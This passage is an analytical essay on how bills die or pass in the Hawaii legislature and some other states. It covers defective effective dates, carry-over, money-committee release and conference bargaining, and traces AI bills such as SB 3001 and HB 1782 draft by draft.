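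SB 833, which would have required human oversight of AI in places such as power and water systems, shows how long a bill can survive before a committee holds it. In spring 2025 it was on the Senate's suspense file with two other AI bills, SB 11 on deepfakes and SB 468 on personal data, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Held in suspense*. SB 833 passed the Senate, carried over into 2026 and reached the Assembly's fiscal committee, which held it about 15 months after its first suspense decision.

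A bill could stall even after passing the suspense hearing. The Assembly committee approved SB 813, a bill on AI standards, with amendments, but sent it back to the Rules Committee with 18 days left in the session.

### What carry-over is worth

Unpassed bills that carry over into the second year of a Hawaii legislature rarely pass, though legislators often cite carryover to console disappointed supporters. In an earlier column, Fukumoto found that across five two-year legislatures, an average of 2,660 bills carried over and 21 of them, or 0.8%, passed. By comparison, 322 bills reached the governor in 2025, equal to about 10% of that year's introductions.

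A few carried bills have much better odds than this average. Most of those that became law had reached a conference committee the year before. In the year Fukumoto wrote, 203 bills died in conference. If that is typical, and if between half and all of the 21 successes came from that group, a bill that died in conference had roughly a 5% to 10% chance the next year, and any other carried bill had a chance below 0.5%. Sponsorship also mattered, since committee chairs or chamber leaders had introduced nearly two-thirds of the carried bills that passed.

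Chairs have little reason to return to carried-over bills. In 2022 they had 2,555 of them and 2,644 new bills, and people were lobbying them about the new ones. Legislators who still want a proposal passed often refile it as a new bill to give it priority, even though carry-over exists partly to make refiling unnecessary. A low success rate for carried-over bills therefore understates how often the proposals in them succeed.

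Some carried-over bills survive because of their titles rather than their contents. A Hawaii bill's text must fit its title, so a chair who faces a sudden problem late in the session looks for an existing bill with a suitable title and replaces the text. Legislators call such a bill a vehicle. A dormant AI bill with a broad title could return this way with provisions its sponsor never proposed.

Carry-over is harder to obtain in Maine, where committee chairs must ask legislative leaders in writing for permission to hold a bill for the next session. Fukumoto thinks a similar rule in Hawaii would leave advocates with fewer bills to follow but give leaders even more control over what gets discussed.

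### Deliberate killing or triage?

Russell Ruderman and Gary Hooser, both former Hawaii senators, think leaders deliberately use the money committees to kill bills. Ruderman told Wiens that leaders can call a popular bill fiscal so that the money chairs can stop it. Hooser said a floor vote on a controversial bill could hurt less powerful legislators with their voters, while the money chairs are strong enough "to take the hit." Nakamura denied sending bills to Finance solely to have them killed. She said the legislature starts with 3,000 bills and sends the governor about 250, so bills must stop at many points along the way.

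Both accounts can be true. A shortage of time explains why so many bills die, but someone still has to choose which ones.

Legislatures do have limited time and money. Colorado can give every bill a hearing because it limits members to five bills a session, with some exceptions. Hawaii has many duplicate bills, according to Fukumoto, because each legislator wants to be the one who introduced an idea, and a chair can ignore the extra copies without killing the policy. California's suspense results also seem to depend on the budget. In an earlier August round, during a budget crunch, the committees stopped about a third of 830 bills, CalMatters reported. They stopped about a quarter in 2026.

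Other evidence fits poorly with triage alone. If time were the main obstacle, chambers with longer sessions should pass more of the bills that the other chamber sends them. Brown and Garlick found that they tended to pass fewer, which suggests that legislators with more time use it to turn bills away. Some of Hawaii's dead bills also had few steps left. SB 307 had the support of the entire Senate and two House committees, and needed one more hearing to reach the House floor.

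Such cases can't show how often legislators kill bills deliberately. Civil Beat follows bills on ethics and transparency in government, which legislators have particular reasons to dislike, so its list of dead bills would look suspicious even if most bills died for lack of time. A referral to a money committee isn't evidence of hostility on its own either, since two bills in three receive one. Karl Rhoads, who chairs the Senate judiciary committee, provides stronger evidence. He considers many of the disputed referrals reasonable, but he told Wiens that the money committees are typically "the stopper committees," and that a bill the caucus wants dead will probably die there if it has not died already.

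A direct test would look only at bills that cost the state nothing and compare those that leaders sent to a money committee with those they did not, matching them by subject, sponsor and earlier votes. If the referral affected only bills that divided the majority, that would support Hooser's explanation. No one appears to have run this test for Hawaii.

### What changes when chairs can't refuse a hearing

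Political scientists have compared states with different rules to test whether committee chairs ignore bills only to ration time or to protect their party. If chairs only ration time, taking away their power to ignore bills should change how busy the floor is but not who wins there. If they are protecting their party, it should lose more often once they can't ignore bills.

In a paper included in Jackman (2013), *The institutional foundations of majority party power*, Sarah Anzia and Molly Jackman measured those losses with the majority roll rate, the percentage of passing bills that most of the majority party opposed. They surveyed the clerks and secretaries of all 99 state legislative chambers about which rules existed and which ones members used. Controlling for the size of the majority, the distance between the parties and the divisions within each, they found significantly lower roll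 rates where committees appointed by the majority could decline to hear or report bills, and where leaders could keep bills off the floor calendar. *Legislative Effectiveness and Institutional Design* (Howard and Provins, 2026) treats control of the calendar as a source of party power separate from the committees.

The power to block bills also affects what becomes law. Using state budgets from 1982 to 2010, Jackman found that spending shifted more after a change of party in states where the majority could block bills. *Stalemate in the States*, a later study, found that such rules slow policy change more than polarization alone would predict.

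Two findings limit how widely these results apply. Jackman also found that blocking power almost never affected outcomes in chambers where an ordinary majority could force a bill out of committee, reorder the calendar or vote on committee assignments. The rules had this effect even though members rarely used them. Hawaii lets a third of a chamber recall a bill, which should make its chairs weak, but they do not appear to be. One explanation is that roll rates measure conflict between a majority party and its opponents, while Hawaii's chairs mostly settle disputes among Democrats, who hold nearly all the seats.

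Shor and Kistner found that state legislatures pass bills over the opposition of most majority-party members four times as often under Republican majorities as under Democratic ones, and the pattern holds even within a single chamber. Rules can't explain that difference, since they rarely change when party control does. They may still matter, but how united the majority is and how it uses its powers must matter too.

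Before 1988, committee chairs in Colorado's legislature could shelve a bill without a vote. That year, 72% of voters approved the GAVEL amendment (Give A Vote to Every Legislator). The amendment, whose wording appears in Ballotpedia's *Colorado Measure Referral, Initiative 8 (1988)*, requires committees to vote on every bill, puts approved bills on the calendar in the order committees report them, and bars parties from binding their members' votes. CPR News' *Want A Congress That Gets It Done?* (2019) reports that five other states also required a hearing and a vote on every bill, but that only Colorado had the rule in its constitution.

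The political scientists Mike Binder and Vlad Kogan compared votes in the Colorado House before and after the change. State officials were not up for election that year, so the governor, the speaker and most members stayed the same, which makes the rule a likelier cause of any difference. After the change, bills passed more often despite opposition from the Republican majority, usually with votes from Democrats and some moderate Republicans. This means chairs had been blocking some bills that would have passed on the floor, as the deliberate account predicts.

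Leaders adapted by sending bills they disliked to what Coloradans call kill committees, filled with loyal members from safe districts who could vote no without risk. The bills still died, but in recorded votes. Denied hearings therefore can't explain why AI bills in Colorado become law less often than the state's other bills.

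## Defective effective dates

In February 2026, a Hawaii House committee approved HB 1782, a bill to protect minors who use AI companions, but changed its start date to July 1, 3000, so that nobody could finish the bill without more negotiation. Hawaii legislators call this a defective effective date. They use it so often that Civil Beat (2023) had to reassure a reader that a jaywalking bill's start date of March 22, 2075, was not a typo.

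### How the device works

A defective effective date depends on the rule that both chambers must pass the same text. Civil Beat's *HB 2137* (2026), the database page for a bill against harmful deepfakes, shows every step. House committees set the effective date at July 1, 3000, and kept it through three drafts before the House passed the bill. If the Senate had passed the same text, the law would have had no effect until 3000. The Senate had to change at least the date, and any change sends a bill back to the House. The House therefore kept a say over the final wording, whatever else the Senate changed.

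The second chamber can then write in a real date, and if the first chamber accepts that version, the bill is finished without a conference committee. But the second chamber may want a hold of its own. In HB 2137, the Senate replaced the House's date with another impossible one, January 1, 2077, so the House could not finish the bill by agreeing to the Senate's version. A conference committee had to write a text that could work as law. Its draft made the bill effective on the governor's approval, which came on July 14, 2026.

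When conference negotiators agree, they replace the placeholder date with the real one in moments. In a 2025 conference meeting on solitary confinement, transcribed by Civil Beat, Representative Della Au Belatti confirmed that the House had release, the consent of the money committees' chairs. She then read out the bill's terms, starting with an effective date of July 1, 2025. If the negotiators don't agree, the bill dies at adjournment with the placeholder still in it.

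Conference is the usual route to enactment, but not the only one. The Legislative Reference Bureau's *Bills Enacted by the Hawaii State Legislature Regular Session of 2026* (2026) lists 133 House bills that became law, and about 110 of them have a conference draft. For most of the others, the House accepted the Senate's amendments. The Senate passed the remaining five unchanged, which makes sense only if the House had already given them real effective dates.

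Hawaii legislators also used a defective effective date on the 2022 minimum wage increase. As introduced, HB 2510 would have started the first raise on July 1, 2022. The next draft moved the date to December 25, 2040. Negotiators settled the final language in the last hours of conference, and the bill took effect on June 23, 2022, when Governor David Ige signed it. The first raise came within months, although the middle draft, read literally, would have delayed it by 18 years.

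### Why legislators use it

The Legislative Reference Bureau's short public explanation, *“Defective” Effective Dates*, calls these dates placeholders for bills that need cleanup or negotiation. The date guards against final passage before legislators have resolved their concerns, usually in conference near the end of the session. The explanation stresses that the date does not invalidate a bill.

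Representative Nicole Lowen, who chaired the House energy and environment committee, gave a similar account at a hearing in January 2023. She said legislators insert the date when they want a bill to move forward but are not ready to commit to its contents. If the House inserts the date before sending a bill to the Senate, it knows the bill will come back. Lowen then gave the same date to several bills, including HB 389, a tax credit for carbon sequestration that she had helped introduce. She was unlikely to want her own bill to fail, so a defective date is not in itself a sign of hostility.

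Lowen also explained that the House had adopted July 1, 3000, as its standard placeholder for all committees that year. Earlier placeholders had varied. The wage bill had 2040, and the Legislative Reference Bureau gives 2050 and 2222 as examples. A single, absurd date is practical because a law might plausibly set a deadline for 2040 but not for 3000. The Senate had not adopted this standard by 2026, when its committees were using 2050 and 2077.

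The practice appears to be a custom. Civil Beat found no mention of defective dates in either chamber's rules or manuals, and the legislature's online glossary defined only an ordinary effective date.

HB 1782 offers some support for the official explanation, because legislators kept working on the text. According to the committee reports in Civil Beat's *HB 1782* (2026), the House judiciary committee asked later committees to clarify what "material risk of harm" meant, and the Senate's April draft added a definition. The House consumer protection committee suggested July 1, 2027, as a real start date but left July 1, 3000, in the bill. Committee reports can therefore help readers find a bill's intended start date when the text doesn't give it.

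Still, the Senate could have added its definition to a bill with an ordinary date. The placeholder date only stops the second chamber from sending the bill to the governor without the first chamber's further consent.

### The complaint about closed doors

According to a 2023 Civil Beat article, the device can look to the public like a sneaky way for lawmakers to settle their differences behind closed doors, and it hints at distrust between the two chambers. Another Civil Beat column points out that by the time a bill comes out of conference with a real date, lawmakers have already made their deal and the public has no further chance to testify. People can still contact individual legislators before the final vote, but according to the column, this probably does little.

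HB 2137 shows how much can change after the last public hearing. The Senate's version required a clear label on realistic AI imitations that people publish without the subject's consent. A separate part required advertisers to disclose some uses of synthetic performers, which are AI-generated figures that resemble no identifiable person. The conference draft dropped both requirements. The cuts may have been sensible, but supporters had no hearing at which to defend the requirements.

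The defective date is only part of the reason the public loses its chance to testify. That happens in conference, where a bill can end up anyway if the two chambers pass different versions. The placeholder makes conference nearly certain, because a defective date in both versions leaves the chambers something to settle even if they agree on every duty in the bill.

A defective effective date also makes it easier to vote yes. No one voted against HB 1782 in nine recorded committee and floor votes, and the Senate passed it 25–0. But everyone voting knew that the text could not become a working law. Members with doubts had little reason to oppose it, since they could expect another chance to object or could let the bill expire in conference. So unanimous votes on a bill with a defective date are weaker evidence of support than they look.

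### Blank amounts

Legislators can similarly "blank the amount" in a bill by replacing a number with an empty space, often in an appropriation, a provision that sets aside public money. The Civil Beat column gives the example of SB 1474, which proposed raising the general excise tax, Hawaii's broad tax on business income. One draft would have given the state education department a blank percentage of the revenue or a blank number of dollars, whichever was greater.

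The column rightly describes blanks as more troublesome than defective dates. A legislator who would accept raising the tax from 4% to 4.5% might reject 7%, so a vote on a bill with a blank rate is weak evidence of support for the final one. The tax department normally estimates how a bill would change revenue, but it can't do so without a figure. When only the date is defective, people can still read the rest of the proposal and testify on what it would require.

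Leaving amounts blank is also a weaker safeguard than a defective effective date, because a bill with a real start date and missing amounts can become law by mistake or neglect. This happened in 1999 with Act 306, which created tax credits for building or renovating resorts and certain other facilities. Each credit was a percentage of the project's costs, but the legislature enacted the law with the percentages still blank. The tax department announced that it would not allow any credit.

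A proposal can also be funded even if its bill dies. In 2025, bills to create an Aloha Intelligence Institute at the University of Hawaii died, but Blair (2025) reports that the institute received $2 million through the state budget. Representative Andrew Garrett, who chaired the House higher education committee, credited the work of Donovan Dela Cruz, chair of the Senate's money committee.

### Other states

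Hawaii may be unusual in using the start date this way. Civil Beat searched material from the California, Oregon and Washington legislatures and from NCSL for the term, and found only ordinary effective dates. The search could have missed the same practice under another name.

Such a device would also matter less in California, where conference committees are rare, and in Nebraska, which has no second chamber.

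### Real delays

An effective date one or two years away is usually a real proposal, but one decades or centuries away almost never is. Many enacted laws start well after the governor signs them. Hawaii's HB 1753, a 2026 law on social media, takes effect on July 1, 2027. Among the state's House bills that became law in 2026, none kept a placeholder date, and the latest fixed start date is July 1, 2028, for parts of a law on meat donation.

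Some real effective dates depend on an event. Part of SB 1432, which concerns the former leprosy settlement at Kalaupapa, takes effect one year after the settlement's last patient resident dies. The date can't be known in advance, but the legislature intends that part to take effect.

One draft can contain both kinds of date. According to a Hawaii Senate committee report on SB 3001, the chatbot bill that became law in 2026, the committee delayed the bill's operative provisions to July 1, 2027, and separately inserted an effective date of July 1, 2050. The 2027 date was a proposal for when companies would have to comply, while the 2050 date kept the bill from becoming final. The enacted law dropped both dates and took effect on approval, except that companies do not have to file annual reports until January 2028.

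Tracker summaries can mislead readers who don't distinguish real effective dates from defective ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026) gives August 3, 2025, as the start date of Arkansas's law on AI-generated content, and the law did begin to apply that day. But when a summary of a pending Hawaii bill ends with "Effective 7/1/3000", that date doesn't show when anyone would have to comply. Even a real date can change, as it did when Colorado postponed its AI law after enacting it.

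### The record among Hawaii's AI bills

The Council of State Governments counted 23 AI bills introduced in Hawaii in 2025, and Blair reports that none passed. The table covers three AI bills from that year and six from 2026. "None added" means that no committee amended the bill, so it kept whatever effective date its sponsor wrote.

| Bill | Subject | Defective date | Furthest stage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
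| SB 640 (2025) | Chatbots | None added | First committees | Died |
| HB 1384 (2025) | AI | Probably | Passed the House | Died |
| HB 546 (2025) | AI | Probably | Senate money committee | Died |
| HB 2500 (2026) | Algorithmic decisions | None added | First committee | Died |
| SB 2967 (2026) | Algorithmic decisions | None added | First committee | Died |
| HB 2502 (2026) | Chatbots | July 1, 3000 | Second committee | Died |
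| HB 1782 (2026) | Minors and AI companions | July 1, 3000, then January 1, 2077 | Awaiting conference | Died |
| HB 2137 (2026) | Deepfakes | July 1, 3000, then January 1, 2077 | Conference | Became law |
| SB 3001 (2026) | Chatbots | July 1, 2050, then July 1, 3000 | Conference | Became law |

All three 2025 bills carried over to 2026, but none is among that year's acts. FastDemocracy's *SB 640* (2025) shows two Senate committees deferring that bill on February 7. FastDemocracy's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records 48 House votes for HB 1384 and, as its last action, the carry-over to 2026. Plural Policy's *HB 546* (2025) shows that bill reaching the Senate's money committee in March. The two House bills are marked "probably" because they left the House in the years when its usual placeholder effective date was July 1, 3000.

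Committees add a defective date to bills they have already decided to advance, so the date shows a bill's past progress, not what will happen to it next. In the table, two of the four bills with a confirmed placeholder became law, and none of the three without one did. But those three, SB 640, HB 2500 and SB 2967, never reached the stage at which a committee would have added the date.

Among bills at the same stage, the effective date does not show which will survive. On February 6, 2026, the House technology committee approved HB 1782 and HB 2502, each by 7–0, and gave both the same new date "to encourage further discussion." Both then went to the consumer protection committee, which heard HB 1782 but took no recorded action on HB 2502. The Senate committee that amended SB 3001 used the same phrase, so the stated reason is no more useful than the date for predicting a bill's fate.

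HB 1782 and HB 2137 are an even closer match. Both had an effective date of July 1, 3000, in three House drafts and January 1, 2077, in two Senate drafts, yet one became Act 247 and the other died.

HB 1782 died at the conference stage, which a defective effective date is meant to force. The House rejected the Senate's amendments on April 16 and named its conference members on April 22. The Senate received notice the next day, and the bill's history ends there, with no Senate conference members or conference draft listed. The legislature adjourned on May 8, according to the Legislative Reference Bureau's *Bills Passed by the Hawaii State Legislature Regular Session of 2026* (2026). ungovr's *Hawaii* (2026), a summary of the state's AI legislation, dates the bill's death to that day, though negotiators had probably given up on it earlier.

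The most likely reason is that the legislature no longer needed HB 1782, because SB 3001 covered much of the same ground. SB 3001's final text includes findings about children and chatbots that match HB 1782's almost word for word. No other bill in the table overlapped with HB 2137 in this way. If that explanation is right, an advocate in April would have learned more from comparing HB 1782 with SB 3001 than from studying HB 1782's start date.

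Nine bills are too few to rule out a small effect, and they aren't a random sample. There is also no comparison group, because every AI bill that is known to have cleared its first committee and whose effective date is confirmed had a defective date. A proper test would take all the bills that crossed over in several sessions, sort them by whether they had a real date or a placeholder, and compare how many became law within each subject and committee.

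Such a test might well find that a real effective date at crossover is a good sign, since it means the first chamber is willing to let the second finish the bill. The five House bills that the Senate passed unchanged in 2026 fit that idea. Four dealt with adoptions, vacancies, protection orders and state supreme court review, and the fifth funded the legislature. These subjects are mostly routine, so the bills may have passed easily for reasons unrelated to their effective dates.

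## Bargaining in conference committees

About five in six of the House bills that became law in Hawaii in 2026 went through a conference committee, where a few members of each chamber wrote the final text. Many other bills die in conference, including nearly half of the Hawaii bills that reached it in 2023.

### How a conference works

A conference begins when the chamber that first passed a bill formally disagrees with the other chamber's amendments. The Senate president and the House speaker then each appoint members, called conferees or managers, to negotiate. According to the Hawaii Legislative Reference Bureau's *Conference Committees* (2026), the lead negotiators are usually the chairs of the committees that first handled the bill.

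A House rule bars any representative who voted against a bill on third reading from joining its conference. The bureau explains that some opponents vote "aye with reservations" so they can still reshape the bill in conference or block a compromise. A lopsided House vote for a bill can therefore include opponents who plan to fight it later.

Hawaii's presiding officers agree on conference rules each spring. Under the State Legislature's *Joint House and Senate Committees on Conference Procedures* (2026), conferees had from April 20 to May 1. Chairs had to announce a first meeting 24 hours ahead but could reconvene later the same day by saying so at the meeting. Anyone could watch, but the public couldn't testify, and only the chairs could speak unless they let someone else do so.

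Each chamber's conferees vote separately, so neither chamber's members can outvote the other's. A majority of each group must be present, including its lead chair, the member its chamber lists first. If a lead chair is more than 30 minutes late, the committee cannot meet without another 24 hours' notice, so one absence in the last days before the deadline can end a bill.

In 2026, conferees had to file an agreed text by April 29, or by May 1 if the bill had been referred to a money committee. After 48 hours' notice, both chambers voted on the whole text on May 6 or May 8. Members could not amend it, so a member who disliked part of it had to accept that part or vote against the bill.

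The rules also limit conferees to resolving differences between the Senate and House drafts. Except in budget bills, they may not add unrelated or new subjects, and they may not merge separate bills into one. But the presiding officers can waive any of these rules in writing.

The two leaders used that power on the last night of the 2026 conferences. Drafting offices could not finish the paperwork for many fiscal bills by 11:30 p.m., so Kouchi and Nakamura (2026) extended the deadline in *Extension of Final Decking Filing Deadline*. They wrote that letting agreed bills die because of an internal deadline was "not in the interest of the people of Hawai‘i." The deadline therefore mainly stops bills without an agreement, and when a bill with an agreed text dies at the deadline, the two leaders could have saved it.

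### What the public sees

Conferees do most of their bargaining in back rooms and meet in public only to announce a deal or to say that they need more time, according to *What's dead — for now* (Yamachika, 2026), a column by the president of the Tax Foundation of Hawaii.

The transcript in Civil Beat's *Conference Committee* (2026) partly supports him. On April 22, the two judiciary chairs, Representative David Tarnas and Senator Karl Rhoads, took up HB 2050, a bill on partial public financing of elections. Tarnas proposed the House's version because it cost less, with a "clean date" in place of the defective one. He also wanted to let candidates shift more of their allowance between the primary and the general election, which he had already raised with Rhoads's staff. Rhoads agreed, but predicted that "it's all gonna come down to money."

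Senator Donna Kim then asked for the dollar amounts so that the public would know them. Tarnas could not give them from memory and promised a table for the next day. Viewers therefore could not learn what the proposal would cost, even though the chairs had debated it in public.

Other bills took less time. Both chambers had passed SB 2494, which sets a nine-year limit for bringing bribery charges. The Senate's conferees accepted the House's wording, the committee added a real date, and the members voted at once. Rhoads recalled that the two versions of SB 2532, which requires candidates to file campaign finance forms electronically, differed only in the date. But the chairs could not finish that bill because they still needed permission from both money committees.

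### The theory of the second veto

Committee chairs can stop a bill early by refusing to hear it. In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast (1987) argued that members of Congress's committees have a second veto at the end, because they usually become the conferees. They used this to explain why other members often defer to committees, even though a majority can amend a bill however it likes once it reaches the floor.

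A simplified example shows how the second veto works. Suppose legislators could score chatbot bills for strictness from 0 (current law) to 10. A committee chair wants a 3, and most of the chamber wants an 8. The chamber amends the chair's bill up to 8. The chair now prefers no bill, because 0 is closer to 3 than 8 is. A chair who becomes a conferee can then let the bill die.

Members who foresee this will not push the bill beyond 6, where the chair is indifferent between the bill and current law. The chair may do even better by bringing back a text at 3, because the chamber can't amend it and most members would rather have 3 than current law at 0. The main limit on the chair is that the other chamber's conferees must also agree.

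Keith Krehbiel disputed this in the same journal that year, arguing that a chamber can avoid the second veto. It can accept the other chamber's text or trade amendments without a conference. Leaders can appoint different conferees, and in Congress members can instruct their conferees or take a bill away from them. In his view, a committee has power in conference only because the majority tolerates it. Shepsle and Weingast replied that these remedies are burdensome and that members seldom use them.

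Hawaii fits the theory better than Congress does in one respect, because its defective effective dates make conferences hard to avoid, while Congress now rarely holds them. The second veto matters much less in states where conferences are rare, such as California. A national comparison would need the number of bills each state sends to conference, which nobody seems to publish.

Krehbiel's point about leaders also applies to Hawaii, where the speaker and the Senate president choose the conferees and a bill can't proceed if either appoints nobody. In 2025, this happened to SB 353, which would have stopped governors from suspending the public records law in an emergency. Both chambers had passed versions unanimously, according to Wiens (2025). The governor's administration opposed the bill mainly because another section would have let legislators end some emergency proclamations. No one explained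 why the bill had no conferees.

### Release

Hawaii gives another veto to people who may not have taken part in the negotiation. Before conferees can approve a fiscal bill, the House Finance and Senate Ways and Means committees must release it. Under the conference procedures, a representative of each money committee must be present for the decision and approve it. The chair of each money committee that received the bill, or someone the chair chooses, must also sign the conference report by hand.

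The Legislative Reference Bureau defines fiscal bills as those that leaders referred to Ways and Means, Finance or both. Even a bill that spends nothing therefore needs release if it had such a referral, as about two-thirds of Hawaii's bills do. If it went to both committees, either chair can end it by refusing release. The procedures do not require the chair to give a reason or hold a vote, and they give other conferees no way to override a refusal.

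The two chairs can also delay a bill by not releasing it. On April 24, 2026, the conference on HB 1711, a housing bill, had reached an agreement, but neither committee had released the bill, so the conference chairs postponed it until Monday. At another meeting that Civil Beat transcribed, the same conference chairs had an agreed text and the Senate's release but were still waiting for the House's.

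One example of the effect a refusal can have is HB 371, a 2025 bill that would have banned political donations from executives of state and county contractors and grant recipients, and from their immediate families. Wiens cites an investigation by Civil Beat and *The New York Times* that found that people tied to contractors had donated more than $24 million since 2006, about a fifth of all political giving in the state. About $6 million of that went to legislative candidates.

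Rhoads and Tarnas led the negotiation. According to Wiens, Speaker Nadine Nakamura and Senate President Ronald Kouchi had already weakened the bill so that it would mostly not apply to legislators, and the two negotiators accepted this to save the rest. On the last Friday night of conference, the money chairs, Representative Kyle Yamashita and Senator Donovan Dela Cruz, refused to release the bill, and Tarnas had to announce that it had died. Neither chair explained the refusal, although the bill appropriated no state money.

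In an opinion column, Wiens calls the leaders and money chairs "silent assassins," but his facts do not establish a motive. Enforcing the ban would presumably have meant more work for the state's Campaign Spending Commission, and House leaders count added staff work as a fiscal impact. That would justify asking for an estimate or a smaller program, but the chairs asked for neither in public. The strongest criticism of release is that it lets a bill die without anyone having to claim that it costs too much.

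### How many bills survive

In 2023, 421 Hawaii bills went to conference and 218 (52%) survived. The other 203 died, which matches Fukumoto's count. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2023) similarly reported that close to 200 bills died in the final week, out of a little more than 3,100 introduced that session. About one bill in seven reached conference, and one in fourteen survived it.

After so many bills died, Representative Nicole Lowen told the station that "we are still trying to do the post-mortem on exactly why that happened."

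No matching count seems to exist for later years, but the number of bills that survived conference in 2026 was probably similar. About 110 of the 133 House bills that became law that year have a conference draft, and at least 115 Senate bills also became law. If the same proportion of those went through conference, more than 200 bills survived. The survival rate can't be calculated because the number of bills that entered conference is missing. The Legislative Reference Bureau says the legislature's website lists the bills in conference, so an observer could count them each April.

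A rate near 50% is much better than the odds for a newly introduced bill, but it combines very different cases. SB 2494 needed little more than a real date, while HB 371 had powerful opponents. Some bills that died also had a closely related bill that passed.

### SB 3001, draft by draft

Hawaii's 2026 chatbot law, SB 3001, shows how much conferees can change. Civil Beat's *SB 3001* (2026) reproduces all seven versions of the bill, from the text senators introduced on January 23 to the final conference draft. Google and the state's education and health departments testified for the bill. Three technology trade groups (NetChoice, CTIA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association) and the Entertainment Software Association, which represents video game companies, opposed it.

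The House passed its version on April 14, and the Senate disagreed two days later. The House first listed Representative Greggor Ilagan, chair of the technology committee, as its lead negotiator. On April 22, leaders changed the order of the bill's three House referrals, although all three committees had already finished with the bill. They then made Scot Matayoshi, chair of the consumer protection committee, the lead. The reordering had no obvious purpose other than changing the lead, though the bill's history includes no reason for it.

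The conferees met on April 24, 27, 28 and 29. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Notice of Conference Committee Meeting* (2026), the same six committee chairs also negotiated HB 2137, the deepfake bill, whose conferees first met on the morning of April 24. The chairs could have traded a concession on one bill for one on the other, and neither bill's record would show it.

All five House conferees and four of the five senators approved the text on April 29, the deadline for bills not referred to a money committee. The fifth senator was absent. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep* (2026) lists 17 changes to the House draft. The table compares the text introduced in the Senate, the versions each chamber passed and the final law.

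| Provision | As introduced | Senate (SD2) | House (HD3) | Law (CD1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Public chatbots, with six exemptions | Public chatbots, with six exemptions | Public chatbots, no such exemptions | AI companions only |
| Reminders to minors | Hourly | Every three hours | Every three hours | Hourly |
| Limits on collecting and using personal data | None | All users | None | None |
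| Measures against simulated romance with minors | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ban on discouraging minors from leaving | No | No | In part | Yes |
| Officials whom the bill authorizes to sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general and consumer office | None named |
| Annual reports go to | Commerce department | Commerce department | Commerce department | Health department |
| Effective date | On approval | July 1, 2050 | July 1, 3000 | On approval |

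The Senate's version of the bill limited the personal data that companies could collect from users, and barred companies from using that data for targeted advertising and from profiling people to keep them engaged. The first House committee removed all of these provisions, and the conference did not restore them.

The conference struck out the House's rules against chatbots that present themselves to minors as human or as capable of romance, or that use manipulative techniques to prolong a conversation. In February, two Senate committees had removed similar language from the original bill after witnesses warned that a court might treat the bill as a restriction on speech. Matayoshi's committee added the House's longer list in March. The Senate's concern about speech may have prevailed in conference, but the conference report does not mention it.

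In return, supporters of protections for minors gained a flat ban on outputs that discourage a minor from leaving the conversation. Companies must also give parents tools to manage a child's screen time in every case, whereas the House draft had required this only "as appropriate based on relevant risks."

The most important change narrowed which systems the law covers, though it may look like a new label. The conference report lists the replacement of "conversational artificial intelligence services" with "AI companion" as one change and the new definition as another, thirteen items later. The House draft covered any public software that primarily simulates human conversation. The law covers a system only if it is designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship by remembering past interactions to personalize new ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a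 dialogue about personal matters. The wording closely follows New York's 2025 law on AI companions.

The House draft covered customer service bots, but the law does not. The law may also exclude a general-purpose assistant unless it does all three things. The narrower scope probably answered some of the industry's objections, though the report does not give a reason for the change.

The conferees shortened the interval between reminders for minors from three hours to one. The report says they replaced reminders every three hours with hourly ones for minors, but the House draft's three-hour rule already applied only to minors. Both chambers had passed the three-hour interval, and the original bill was the only earlier version with an hourly one. The Senate committees that changed the hourly interval in February said they wanted to bring the bill closer to other states' laws.

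The conferees had authority only over differences between the two drafts, and the drafts did not differ on the interval between reminders. Conferees might answer that the interval was not a new subject. Still, a parent or company that had followed the bill since February would have had no reason to raise it again. The practical effect is also smaller than it looks, because a company can avoid the timed reminders entirely by showing a permanent notice.

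The Hawaii conferees deleted the clause that authorized the attorney general and the Office of Consumer Protection to sue. The clause had allowed court orders, attorneys' fees and damages of at least $1,000 per violation, with the $1,000 awards capped at $1 million per company. The law seems much weaker without the clause, though it still makes every violation an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's general consumer protection statute.

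The Office of Consumer Protection had told a House committee that it could already enforce the chapter of state law that the bill would amend, and it asked for a mention in the bill only to avoid confusion (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026). The general statute sets civil penalties of $500 to $10,000 per violation, with no cap on the total. If courts apply it, deleting the clause raised the maximum the state can collect. The conferees may have intended that, or they may have considered the clause redundant. They kept the ban on lawsuits by private individuals.

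The office also asked for $450,000 to hire a technologist, an attorney and an investigator, but the law provides none of it. Adding the money would probably have brought in the money committees, and the bill would then have needed their release. SB 3001 gives the health department reports to handle every year, which makes it a fiscal bill by the broad definition of fiscal impact that Tarnas gave Wiens, but it never had a money referral. HB 371 also spent nothing, but it had a money referral, so it needed release and died without it.

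The report's list of 17 items omits at least one significant change. The House draft applied to anyone who "develops or makes available" a chatbot, while the law applies to a person who "develops and makes available" an AI companion. Changing "or" to "and" may exempt a company that builds its product on another firm's companion, and perhaps also the firm that built it. The report's last item covers "technical, nonsubstantive amendments," and a drafter may have thought the change belonged there. The conferees also deleted the definition of "personal information," which the consumer office had asked for, but the law still uses the phrase.

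Almost none of the 17 items comes with a reason. The Senate committees' February report did give reasons, citing the speech problem, vague wording and consistency with other states. The written record shows exactly how the conferees changed SB 3001, but little about who wanted each change or what they gave up to get it.

Both chambers passed the conference draft on May 6 with no votes against it and none with reservations. Green (2026) informed legislators in *Gov. Msg. No. 1350* that he had signed it on July 14 as Act 248.

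### The AI bill that never got a meeting

HB 1782, the House's bill on minors and AI companions, passed the House on March 10 and the Senate on April 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence for the Protection of Minors* (2026). SB 3001 passed the Senate on the first date and the House on the second. But HB 1782 then stalled, with no Senate conferees on record.

The last Senate draft of the failed bill, as Civil Beat reproduces it, would have required companies to determine whether a user was a minor and to publish a plan for protecting minors. They would also have had to send the consumer office summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new or substantially changed system. Penalties could have reached $15,000 per violation per day, though a company that documented a good-faith effort to comply would have escaped liability. SB 3001 contains none of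 these provisions.

Other parts of HB 1782 survived in SB 3001. The two bills share findings, and SB 3001's ban on discouraging minors from leaving resembles one in HB 1782, though the HB 1782 ban would have applied only after the user expressed a wish to stop. The rules against merging bills did not prevent this borrowing, perhaps because the conferees left out most of HB 1782's duties.

They also added a finding that the state should avoid making companies collect identity documents to verify age. HB 1782, by contrast, did not require identity documents but might have led companies to collect them to comply with its age requirement. The Senate passed both texts 25–0, 22 days apart.

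## What AI bills give up in order to pass

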